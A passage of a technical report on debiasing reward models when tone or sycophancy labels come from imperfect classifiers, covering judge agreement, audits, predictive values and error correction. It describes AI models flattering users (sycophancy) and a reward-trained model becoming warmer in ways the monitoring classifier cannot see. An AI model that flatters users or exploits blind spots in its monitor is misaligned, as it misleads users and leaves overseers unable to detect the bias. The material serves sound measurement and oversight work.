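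Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added an emoji count and a tone label to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and how positive or negative the subject was. With both variables added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

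The coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Without controls for length and formatting, the tone coefficient rose to 0.042, so part of the apparent appeal of a very positive tone came from the length and formatting that went with it.

The results also suggest that the tone label partly reflected content. Negative answers lost to neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because the label includes justified corrections. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the reply correctly explains that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. LMArena does not report comparing the tone labels with human ones, and warns that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

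### How accurately language models label tone and sycophancy

Tone can be fairly easy to label. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a language model rated empathy in Alibaba's customer-service chats on a three-point scale. It matched trained annotators, who had not seen its ratings, on 95% of 500 chats, with a kappa of 0.88.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three people labelled each of 300 responses, and GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports accuracy above 83% for each of its measures of social sycophancy, and *SyPS* (2026) reports 86.4%. The disagreements in *SyPS* show how hard it is to tell appropriate emotional support from flattery.

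People find these labels difficult too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, pairs of annotators agreed only 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a language model's ratings of flattery and agreement correlated with human ratings at least as well as the human ratings did with one another.

Finer categories make agreement much worse. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined sycophancy in models that reason about images. Its language-model judge had a kappa of at least 0.90 with each of three people on whether the final answer was sycophantic. Kappa was only 0.28 to 0.48 on how the reasoning had drifted towards the user, and the people agreed no better with one another. A developer should therefore have a good reason before splitting a two-level attribute into more levels.

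An overall agreement score can also hide errors that go mostly in one direction. The judge in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) had a kappa of 0.70 with the majority of four annotators, but in almost all of their disagreements, the judge called the response incorrect and the majority called it correct.

Using two language models does not solve this. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two models judged the responses of AI tutors. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases in which the models disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also reviewed 100 random cases in which the models agreed, and found 10 sycophantic responses that both had passed, which an audit of only the disagreements would have missed.

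### Why agreement with the user is the hardest attribute

A person can judge how warm a response is from the response alone. To judge whether it is sycophantic, they also need to know the prompt and the facts. "Yes, that's right" is a correct reply to a user who says the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a sycophantic one to a user who says it is Sydney.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must express a belief, preference or self-image, the response must shift towards it, and the shift must make the response less accurate, less critical or otherwise less sound. Warmth and justified agreement are not enough. A pilot on 48 items gave preliminary evidence that annotators can apply these conditions, but the scheme still needs wider testing.

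This definition is a poor choice of attribute for a causal penalty. Sycophantic responses are worse by definition, so the reward model should score them lower, but the penalty would push their scores towards those of other responses. The attribute should instead be plain agreement, meaning whether the response supports what the user suggested. The developer records separately whether the answer is right:

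| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Justified agreement | Sycophancy |
| Disagrees with the user | Justified correction | Mistaken disagreement |

A penalty can then compare agreeing and disagreeing responses separately among right answers and wrong ones. This works for questions with a known answer. For personal conflicts, *ELEPHANT* uses a Reddit forum's verdicts on whether the person asking was at fault, but these verdicts are themselves a proxy.

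### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose a classifier labels the tone of 1,000 responses, half of which are truly warm:

| | Labelled warm | Labelled neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly warm | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Truly neutral | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly warm responses that the classifier labels warm, and specificity is the share of truly neutral ones that it labels neutral. Both are 0.8 here, which is realistic. The accuracy, precision and recall that *PersistBench* (2026) reports on 50 responses imply that its judge flagged 25 of 31 sycophantic responses and passed 14 of 19 acceptable ones. With so few responses, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 64% to 91% for sensitivity and 51% to 88% for specificity.

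The penalty groups responses by their labels, so the developer also needs to know how many of the responses labelled warm are truly warm. This is the positive predictive value. If $\pi$ is the share of all responses that are truly warm,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

The negative predictive value is the share of responses labelled neutral that are truly neutral. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8:

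| Truly warm share | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 2% | 8% | 99.5% |

When 100 of the 1,000 responses are warm, the classifier correctly labels 80 of them, but it also labels 180 of the 900 neutral responses warm. More than two thirds of the responses labeled warm are actually neutral, so the penalty mostly compares neutral responses with each other.

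Kappa also depends on how common the attribute is. For this classifier, it falls from 0.60 to 0.35 as the share of warm responses drops from 50% to 10%, even though the error rates stay the same. *SyPS* reports a kappa of 0.73 on a sample balanced between responses that GPT-4 had labelled sycophantic and those it had not. Kappa would probably be lower in a dataset where sycophancy is rare.

### Auditing the classifier

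A developer can't rely on error rates from another dataset, so they should audit the classifier on the reward model's own training data. The first step is to write a definition that both the classifier and the human annotators will use. A definition of warmth, for example, might include expressions of care or praise but exclude a routine "Thanks for your question". It helps to try the definition on a small batch. In *ELEPHANT*, annotators discussed their disagreements after a pilot round and then reached a kappa of at least 0.63 on every measure.

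Neither the classifier nor the annotators should know which response the rater chose. Bharadwaj and colleagues show GPT-4o both responses, marked as chosen and rejected, and ask whether each contains jargon. If the model associates jargon with bad answers, it might find more of it in the rejected response. Labelling one response at a time, without the preference label, avoids this.

The developer then draws the audit sample. A simple random sample may contain few examples of a rare attribute, so the developer should group the responses by proxy label, preference label and prompt type, and sample at random within each group. With two tones, two preference labels and three prompt types, there are 12 groups, and 100 responses from each make a sample of 1,200. For a graded attribute, the developer can sample by score. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*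 (2025) selected 10 conversations from the top quartile of each published dataset, 10 from the bottom quartile and 30 from the middle.

At least two people should label each response independently, and the developer should report how well they agreed before discussing their labels. Low agreement means the definition needs work or some responses have no clear label. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, annotators had a kappa of only 0.14 on responses that a length limit had cut off. *SyPS* excluded cases its annotators found unclear. That is reasonable for testing a judge, but the training data will still contain such cases, so the developer should also report how many there are.

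The developer then estimates sensitivity and specificity for each combination of preference label and prompt type. Estimates from the raw counts will be misleading, because the sample contains fixed numbers of responses labelled warm and neutral. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which selected responses by a language model's own scores, notes that such a sample is not meant to show how common the attribute is. Sampling this way also distorts the sensitivity estimate, for the same reason.

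Suppose 10% of responses are warm, and the developer audits 100 responses that the classifier labelled warm and 100 that it labelled neutral. With the error rates above, people would find about 31 truly warm responses in the first group and 3 in the second. The classifier appears to have identified 31 of 34 warm responses, or 91%. But out of every 1,000 responses in the full dataset, it labels 260 warm and 740 neutral. Scaling the audit results to those numbers gives about 81 warm responses identified and 22 missed, so the classifier's sensitivity is about 78%.

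Even this estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three warm responses that the classifier missed. The 95% interval for the share of warm responses among those labelled neutral runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. That uncertainty alone means sensitivity could be from 56% to 95%. Auditing more of the responses labelled neutral would narrow this range the most.

Finally, the developer compares the classifier's error rates across groups. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) warn in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* against treating a classifier's output as the truth, and they define separate error rates for each combination of outcome and confounder. For a reward model, the preference label is much like the outcome, and the prompt type is much like the confounder.

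Suppose the classifier detects 90% of the warm responses among the chosen ones but only 70% among the rejected ones, perhaps because warmth is easier to detect in fluent text. If the two groups contain equal numbers of warm responses, the overall sensitivity is 80%. This is differential error, because the errors are related to the preference label among responses with the same true tone. With 100 truly warm responses sampled at random from each group, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 9 to 31 points, but with 25 from each, it includes zero.

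The classifier's errors can also be related to the reward model's score, which is available only after training. The developer should therefore keep the audited responses, score them with the trained model, and compare the classifier's error rates for high-scoring and low-scoring responses.

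## How classifier errors let the bias back in

An audit measures how often the tone classifier is wrong, but the damage depends mostly on whether its errors are related to the reward model's score. Unrelated errors weaken the penalty, though it still counteracts the bias. If the errors are related to the score, the penalty can fall to zero while a large bias remains, or it can lower the scores of good responses.

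### When errors only weaken the penalty

Let $Z$ be the true tone, with 1 for warm and 0 for neutral, and let $\hat Z$ be the tone the classifier reports. Suppose the error is non-differential. The warm responses that the classifier catches then have the same score distribution as the warm ones it misses, and the same goes for neutral responses. Call the score distributions of truly warm and truly neutral responses $P_1$ and $P_0$. Each proxy group is a mixture of the two, in proportions given by the predictive values from the audit:

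$$P(r \mid \hat Z{=}1) = \text{PPV}\cdot P_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\cdot P_0$$

$$P(r \mid \hat Z{=}0) = (1-\text{NPV})\cdot P_1 + \text{NPV}\cdot P_0$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$P(r \mid \hat Z{=}1) - P(r \mid \hat Z{=}0) = (\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\,(P_1 - P_0)$$

If the factor in front is nonzero, the two proxy groups have the same distribution only if $P_1$ and $P_0$ are equal. A penalty of zero therefore still means that the score is independent of true tone.

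The MMD shrinks by the same factor, because it is a difference between averages over the two groups. Implementations often use the squared MMD, which shrinks by the square of the factor. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8:

| Truly warm share | PPV + NPV − 1 | Squared MMD that remains | True gap behind a measured gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 36% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 8% | 0.36 |
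| 2% | 0.07 | 0.5% | 1.42 |

At a fixed $\lambda$, training will therefore remove less of the bias when warm responses are rare. The penalty also becomes harder to estimate, because the sampling noise in each minibatch doesn't shrink along with the signal.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the same result for fairness constraints. Limiting the difference in how a classifier treats two groups to $\tau$ is equivalent to limiting it to $\tau(1-\alpha-\beta)$ on the noisy groups, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of each noisy group's members that belong in the other. The factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ is the one above in different symbols. Fairness results are relevant here because, as Veitch and colleagues point out, the condition behind the marginal penalty is what fairness researchers call demographic parity, and the one behind the conditional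 penalty is equalized odds.

The conditional penalty can lose more strength than the marginal one, because one tone is often rare within a label group. In the first example dataset, 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones were warm. With the same classifier, the MMD in both groups is multiplied by 0.44, so 19% of the squared MMD remains, compared with 36% for the marginal penalty.

Even random errors can matter in practice. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, trained income classifiers on census data after changing the recorded race of 10% to 50% of people at random. The classifiers met the fairness constraints on the noisy groups, but violations on the true groups grew with the noise. The constraints allowed a small gap between the noisy groups, which attenuation makes smaller than the true gap. This probably explains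 part of the result.

### A zero penalty with the bias intact

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) describes two settings in which an attribute classifier's errors would be non-differential. In the first, the classifier uses features that are unrelated to those used by the model under study, once the true attribute and label are known. In the second, the classifier makes independent random mistakes, as some crowdsourced labels might. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives an example of the first setting, in which one system guesses an applicant's gender from height and another judges the applicant by grades.

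A tone classifier and a reward model have no such separation, because they read the same text. The reward model can therefore learn to score warm phrases that the classifier misses, such as "I can see how much thought you put into this", differently from phrases that the classifier flags.

Take 1,000 responses, half of them truly warm, and a classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. The reward model gives each response either a high score or a low one:

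| | Responses | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, labelled warm | 400 | 100 |
| Warm, labelled neutral | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral, labelled warm | 100 | 0 |
| Neutral, labelled neutral | 400 | 0 |

Of the 500 responses labelled warm, 100 score high, as do 100 of the 500 labelled neutral. Both proxy groups have 20% high scores, so the marginal penalty is zero, even though 40% of truly warm responses score high and no truly neutral ones do.

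Training can easily move towards such a result. Suppose the reward model initially gives high scores to 40% of warm responses, whatever form the warmth takes, and to no neutral ones. Then 32% of the responses labelled warm and 8% of those labelled neutral get high scores. Training can close this gap by lowering the scores of warm responses that the classifier detected or by raising the scores of those it missed. If raters like warmth in any form, raising the scores of the missed responses can also lower the Bradley–Terry loss, and both parts of the loss then favour a larger bonus for warmth that the classifier can't detect.

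For this classifier, the size of the hidden bias has a simple formula. Let $b$ be the share of missed warm responses that score high, and $c$ the share of neutral responses wrongly labelled warm that score high. Whenever the two proxy groups have equal shares of high scores,

$$\text{true gap} = 0.4\,(b - c)$$

The gap comes entirely from how the reward model scores the responses that the classifier mislabelled, and its largest possible value is 40 points.

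The violation in this example also reaches a general limit that Wang and colleagues prove for fairness constraints. If a recorded group is as large as the true one, a model that meets a constraint on the recorded group can violate it on the true group by at most the share of the true group that was mislabelled. Here the classifier mislabels 20% of each group, and the rate of high scores is 20 percentage points above the overall rate for warm responses and 20 points below it for neutral ones.

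Classifier errors can hide more bias when the attribute is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses are warm, the classifier labels 260 responses warm, including 180 neutral ones. A reward model could give high scores to all 100 warm responses and to 208 of the neutral responses labelled neutral. About 31% of the responses in each proxy group would then score high, even though every warm response does and only 23% of neutral ones do.

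These are worst cases, and a real reward model may be far from them, but the proxy labels can't show how far. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for fairness audits by constructing two populations that match on everything an auditor can observe separately. The same classifier has zero true bias in one population and the largest possible bias in the other. The auditor needs at least some examples that include the true attribute, the outcome label and the classifier's output together.

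According to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), a constraint on a proxy can replace the constraint on the true groups during training if the proxy gives the right fairness measurement for every classifier that training could choose, not just for one of them. For a reward model, that means every scoring function the network could learn, including functions that pick out the tone classifier's mistakes, and an audit of the errors before training can't establish that the condition holds for all of these.

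Correcting for bias with noisy labels is sometimes worse than not correcting. Awasthi and colleagues studied a method that randomly changes some of a trained classifier's predictions to equalise its error rates across two groups. The method never increases the bias if the noise in the group labels is unrelated to the predictions, given the true group and outcome, and the two groups' mislabelling rates add up to no more than 1. It can increase the bias when the noise is moderately related to the predictions. The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a reward model, because the method uses each person's true group when it changes the predictions. The counterexample is still a good reason not to assume that a penalty based on imperfect labels can only help.

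### Training a language model on the score

A leak of this kind grows when a developer trains a language model on the score. The usual RLHF objective, where $\beta$ weights the Kullback–Leibler term, has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the fully trained one. Suppose the starting model's responses to every prompt have the same mix as the 1,000-response table, and a high score is one point above a low one. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the probability of each high-scoring response, relative to a low-scoring one, by about 7.4.

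| | Before training | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly warm | 50% | 78% | 96% |
| Labelled warm by the classifier | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 80% | 58% | 51% |

The score has the same distribution in both proxy groups, so making high-scoring responses more likely doesn't change the share of responses labelled warm. A developer who monitors the language model with the classifier that supplied the training labels would conclude that its tone had stayed the same, even though nearly every response had become warm.

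Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, and the mix of responses varies with the prompt. The calculation may be too optimistic because it only changes how common existing responses are. A language model in training can also start using warm phrases that were rare or absent in the preference data, and nobody has measured the classifier's error rates on those phrases.

### When the penalty suppresses quality

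Classifier errors can also make the penalty remove too much. Suppose a developer wants the score to ignore formality, but the classifier tends to mistake good writing for formal writing. Of 1,000 responses, half are formal and half are well written, and the two properties are unrelated:

| | Responses | Labelled formal |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, well written | 250 | 250 |
| Formal, badly written | 250 | 150 |
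| Informal, well written | 250 | 100 |
| Informal, badly written | 250 | 0 |

The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are again 0.8. Of the responses it labels formal, 70% are well written, compared with 30% of those it labels informal. An ideal score that depends only on how well a response is written treats formal and informal responses identically, but it still incurs a marginal penalty for this 40-point gap. By the rule from Zhao and Gordon described earlier, a yes/no score that brings the penalty to zero can be at most 80% accurate. To remove the penalty, training might lower the reward for precise vocabulary or complete sentences, the features that led the classifier to label responses formal.

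The conditional penalty would not affect this ideal score if raters chose every well-written response and rejected every badly written one. When quality varies by degree, conditioning protects the score only partly, because the best of the chosen responses would still be the most likely to get a "formal" label.

Errors related to the preference label have a similar effect. In the previous section's audit example, the classifier detected 90% of warm responses that were chosen but only 70% of those that were rejected. If tone is unrelated to quality, half of all responses are warm, half are good, raters choose exactly the good ones and the classifier's specificity is 0.8, then 55% of the responses labelled warm are good, compared with 45% of those labelled neutral. The classifier created this 10-point gap, and the marginal penalty acts on it.

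Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain how the same kind of error exaggerates measured racial disparities in lending. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. One group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood measures rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. Neighbourhood determines both the loan and the guess, much as good writing affects both the score and the formality label.

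Choosing the most accurate classifier doesn't reliably solve this. Awasthi and colleagues used seven gender classifiers to estimate how much better an income classifier identified high earners of one gender than of the other. The true gap was 11.5 percentage points. Using a support vector machine with 83.8% accuracy, they estimated a gap of 20.5 points. The least accurate classifier, at 82.7%, gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. Six of the seven estimates were too high, which non-differential error can't explain because it shrinks a gap.

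A trained tone classifier is quite likely to use signs of quality if tone and quality go together in its training data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the attribute's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. Training favours a wide margin between the classes, and the classifier can widen it by giving some weight to a main-task feature that helps separate the examples closest to the boundary. The proof concerns linear classifiers, and a language model prompted to judge tone hasn't been trained this way. Its tone labels could still be influenced by a good overall impression, so developers should check for this too.

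Published benchmark results are consistent with over-correction but don't prove it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing debiasing methods consistently lost accuracy on pairs where the more stylish response was better and gained accuracy where it was worse. Even a perfect correction would be expected to lose some accuracy on the first group, because favoring style helped on those pairs. Over-correction would add to that loss, but the benchmark can't distinguish between these two sources. The paper's own method, which intervenes after training, mostly avoided the trade-off, but when it targeted a bias related to paragraphs, accuracy fell on the pairs it was supposed to help.

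*Proxy Fairness* (2018) finds that badly chosen proxy groups can reduce both accuracy and fairness for the true groups. Its analysis suggests that a few loose constraints can safely bring some improvement, but many strict ones may do harm. Reward model developers therefore have reason to be cautious about raising $\lambda$ or adding attribute categories before they know how the classifier's errors relate to quality.

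### Attribute information that survives removal

The MMD penalty acts on scores, but some debiasing methods try to remove the attribute from the reward model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes the score. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) do this with DIR, a method they present in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They object that forcing score distributions to match can collapse the scores of responses that serve different functions. DIR instead trains a small network to predict the bias label from the hidden states of both responses in a pair, and trains the reward model to reduce the information this network can use.

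The predicted preference is computed from the hidden states, so it can't contain more information about the attribute than they do. If an estimate is an upper bound on the information in the hidden states, it is also an upper bound on the information in the preference. But the estimate depends on how well the small network predicts the label. If the network misses a pattern, the estimate can be low even though the hidden states still contain the information.

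Elazar and Goldberg (2018) observed this kind of failure in a related method in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary, a second classifier, tried to predict the author's race from the network's hidden states. The network learned to make the adversary fail, and by the end of training the adversary was 49% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same hidden states, and it reached 56% accuracy.

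They repeated the test with another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user:

| Attribute | Recovered without removal | Recovered after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In every case the adversary's own accuracy was close to 50% by the end of training. For gender and age, most of the recoverable information was still recoverable after the removal.

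Kumar and colleagues show how the remaining information can affect the classifier's predictions. In their two-feature example, the main task is to predict a person's profession, and the adversary is supposed to remove gender. The adversary can only guess gender from a representation that uses just the profession feature, but it can also only guess from one that mixes in some gender information. Both representations predict profession perfectly. Training favors the mixed one because it has a wider margin, so the final classifier uses gender even though the adversary can't detect it.

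They also tested a method that removes the attribute from a finished representation by projecting out the directions a classifier uses to detect it. When they applied this method to a task classifier that didn't use the attribute, the task classifier either began to use it or became less accurate. As the correlation between task and attribute rose, the projection removed more of the useful features, until the task classifier was guessing.

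These results are most relevant to DIR and other methods that rely on a jointly trained classifier. They are weaker evidence against the MMD penalty, which compares distributions of a single number and doesn't use an adversary. Information in the hidden states also doesn't necessarily affect the score. But all of these methods need attribute labels, so errors like the 100 missed warm responses in the earlier example threaten each of them. Even a perfect adversary trained on wrong labels would remove information about those labels rather than about the true attribute.

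### Errors from coarse bins

Measuring length requires no classifier, but sorting lengths into bins creates a similar problem. The penalty compares scores between bins, so it misses how scores vary with length within a bin. Suppose the bins are 200 words wide, lengths are spread evenly, and the score rises by two points from the bottom of each bin to the top, then drops back at the start of the next. The scores have the same distribution in every bin, so the penalty is zero, but a language model trained on the score would learn to write responses just short of a bin boundary.

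A network is unlikely to learn such a regular sawtooth by accident. An open-ended top bin is a more realistic danger. If the last bin holds every response over 600 words, the score can rise steadily from 600 words to 2,000, as long as the overall spread of scores in that bin matches the spread in the other bins. The language model can then raise its score by writing longer responses within that bin.

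Tone has the same problem when the developer reduces a graded scale to two levels, neutral and warm. Even if both groups have the same distribution of scores, responses may score high for different reasons in each. For example, the reward model might give high scores to the best fifth of the neutral responses and the most effusive fifth of the warm ones. The share of high scores would be the same in both groups, but the warm responses would get theirs by flattering the user.

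Binary labels for pairs also lose information. For length, DIR records only which response is longer, not by how much. A reward model could prefer the longer response when the difference is large and the shorter one when it is small. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, the model's preference would carry no information about which response was longer, even though it depended entirely on length.

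If the bins come from a classifier's probability, the choice of threshold also affects the penalty. Chen and colleagues found in mortgage data that assigning people to racial groups by a probability threshold generally exaggerated the disparity, and that the size of the error varied strongly with the threshold. A developer who labels every response with a warmth probability above 0.5 as warm could therefore get a noticeably different penalty with a threshold of 0.7.

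### When proxy labels can only weaken an effect

One theorem appears to rule out the worst of these problems. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, study how a property of a text, such as politeness, affects what a reader does. They prove that replacing the true property with a classifier's label can shrink the estimated effect but can't reverse it. Let $\tau(c)$ be the effect of the property among texts whose other relevant content is $c$. The estimate based on proxy labels is then

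$$\psi_{\text{proxy}} = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\,(1-\epsilon_0(c)-\epsilon_1(c))\;\tau(c)\,\big]$$

Among texts with content $c$, $\epsilon_0(c)$ is the share of those labelled polite that are impolite, and $\epsilon_1(c)$ is the share of those labelled impolite that are polite. The expression in brackets is again the factor PPV + NPV − 1, calculated separately for each kind of content.

The theorem requires the analyst to adjust for everything else in the text that affects the reader, and polite and impolite versions must both be possible for any such content. The classifier must do better than chance. The property must always help or always hurt. Finally, whether the classifier was right must be independent of the outcome, given the true property and the other content.

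A causal penalty doesn't meet these conditions in general. When the outcome is the reward model's score, the marginal penalty doesn't adjust for the rest of the text, and the conditional penalty adjusts only for the preference label. Pryzant and colleagues prove that if the estimate isn't adjusted for the rest of the text, errors correlated with the outcome can bias it by any amount, even if the classifier is highly accurate.

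Adjusting for the text wouldn't fix the problem in the example with 100 missed warm responses. Their model treats politeness as a single yes/no property that a reader perceives, but the reward model in the example responds to the particular form of warmth, giving high scores to all of the missed warm responses and only a quarter of the flagged ones. If the analyst counts the form of warmth as other content, no neutral response has that content, so there is nothing to compare the warm responses with. If the analyst leaves it out, the classifier's errors still predict the score.

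The requirement that the effect always have the same sign is also doubtful. Suppose 40% of prompts are about bereavement, where warmth adds one point to the score, and 60% are about tax, where it subtracts one. The average effect is −0.2. If the factor in the formula is 0.9 for bereavement, where warmth is obvious, and 0.4 for tax, the estimate is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 \times 1 \;+\; 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.12$$

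The estimate now has the wrong sign, although the classifier does better than chance on both topics.

Pryzant and colleagues tested the adjustment on real Amazon music reviews, simulating whether each product got a click so that they knew the true effect of a positive review. In a deliberately difficult case, a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15 percentage points. Using word-list labels and adjusting only for product type gave an estimate of a 6-point increase. Their full method, which improves the labels and adjusts for the text with a language model, gave an estimate close to zero, which avoided the false increase but missed nearly all of the true effect.

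In easier cases, where a positive review raised the chance of a click by 8 to 19 points, the full method came within about half a point of the true effect on average. Its estimates got worse as label accuracy fell, and below 80% accuracy no method estimated the effect well. That threshold may not apply to other data, but several of the sycophancy judges described earlier agreed with people only 81% to 86% of the time.

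## Correcting the penalty for classifier errors

A developer who knows how often the tone classifier is wrong can correct its totals without knowing which labels are wrong. The standard method, matrix adjustment, works well for a single percentage if the error rates are accurate. But a causal penalty compares whole distributions of scores, which are much harder to correct this way. Human labels on a random subset of responses are probably a better basis for the penalty.

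### Inverting the error rates

Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones are truly warm, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. Out of 100 chosen responses, it correctly flags 56 of the 70 warm ones and wrongly flags 6 of the 30 neutral ones, so it labels 62% as warm. It labels 38% of rejected responses as warm, so the measured gap is 24 points instead of the true 40.

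Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes how to run this calculation backwards. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the true shares of warm and neutral responses, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ the reported shares, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} \hat p_1 \\ \hat p_0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} s & 1-c \\ 1-s & c \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p_1 \\ p_0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_1 = \frac{\hat p_1 - (1-c)}{s + c - 1}$$

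For chosen responses this gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.6 = 70%, and for rejected ones (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.6 = 30%. The corrected gap is 40 points, which is also the 24-point gap divided by 0.6. The developer now has the joint distribution of true tone and preference label, without knowing the true tone of any particular response.

Dividing by 0.6 works only if the classifier has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose specificity is only 0.7 among chosen responses, perhaps because the classifier labels some fluent writing as warm. It then labels 65% of chosen responses as warm, the measured gap is 27 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives 45 points. Pooling the audit across groups gives a specificity of 0.77 and a corrected gap of 47 points, which is even further off. Using each group's own error rates recovers the true gap of 40 points.

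Wood-Doughty and colleagues use such group-specific rates, but their 2018 paper defines them as the share of each reported label that is wrong. Pearl's formula requires the share of each true class that the classifier mislabels. Anyone who used the paper's definition in the formula would get an estimate of 47% for chosen responses instead of 70%.

### When the correction makes things worse

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on synthetic data and on Yelp reviews. With the Yelp data, they estimated how being positive affects a review's chance of receiving a "Useful" flag, adjusting for whether the reviewer had received such flags before. They hid the star ratings, predicted from the words whether each review was positive, and estimated the classifier's error rates on a small labelled set. They then measured how far each estimated effect was from the one obtained with the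 true ratings.

The corrected estimates varied enormously. On the synthetic data, treating the classifier's output as the truth worked much better than correcting it, probably because the classifier was almost perfect and left little to correct. With a larger vocabulary, the corrected estimates were again generally worse than the uncorrected ones, though better than estimates from the small labelled set alone. The correction formula sometimes divided by a very small number, which turned small mistakes in the error rates into huge over-corrections.

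The matrix inversion works when the error rates are right. Pryzant and colleagues gave the correction the true error rates in a simulation of clicks on Amazon products. Its estimates were 0.13 percentage points from the true effect on average, while three uncorrected estimates were off by 2.4 to 4.4 points.

In a later study, *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) built datasets in which a hidden yes/no variable influenced the text. The true effect of a treatment was 0.1, but ignoring the hidden variable would give an estimate of −0.1. On text from a small version of GPT-2, matrix adjustment had an average error of 0.01 to 0.10, depending on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the text. Three methods that didn't use labels for the hidden variable had errors of 0.09 to 0.20. Across all the datasets, the corrected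 estimate was within 0.05 of the truth whenever the classifier was more than 80% accurate.

These conditions were favourable because the text depended only on the hidden variable, which made the classifier's errors non-differential. Even so, with about 200 or more labels, analysing the labelled examples alone worked as well as the correction. Wood-Doughty and colleagues note that the correction can still help when the labels come from another dataset, for example because a hospital can't annotate its own records. A reward model developer who audits the training data doesn't have that problem.

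The same pattern appears in the example with the 40-point gap. Suppose people label 200 random chosen responses and 200 random rejected ones from a very large dataset:

| Method | Systematic error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels, uncorrected | 16 points too low | Close to 0 |
| Matrix adjustment | None | ±13 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | None | ±9 points |
| Human and proxy labels combined | None | ±7 points |

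Matrix adjustment does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate error rates, not to estimate directly how many responses are warm. The combined method uses the audit to estimate the share of truly warm responses under each proxy label, then applies those shares to the whole dataset.

With very few labels, matrix adjustment can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct rates reported by a language-model judge. On one dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, and the correction could not recover any of them.

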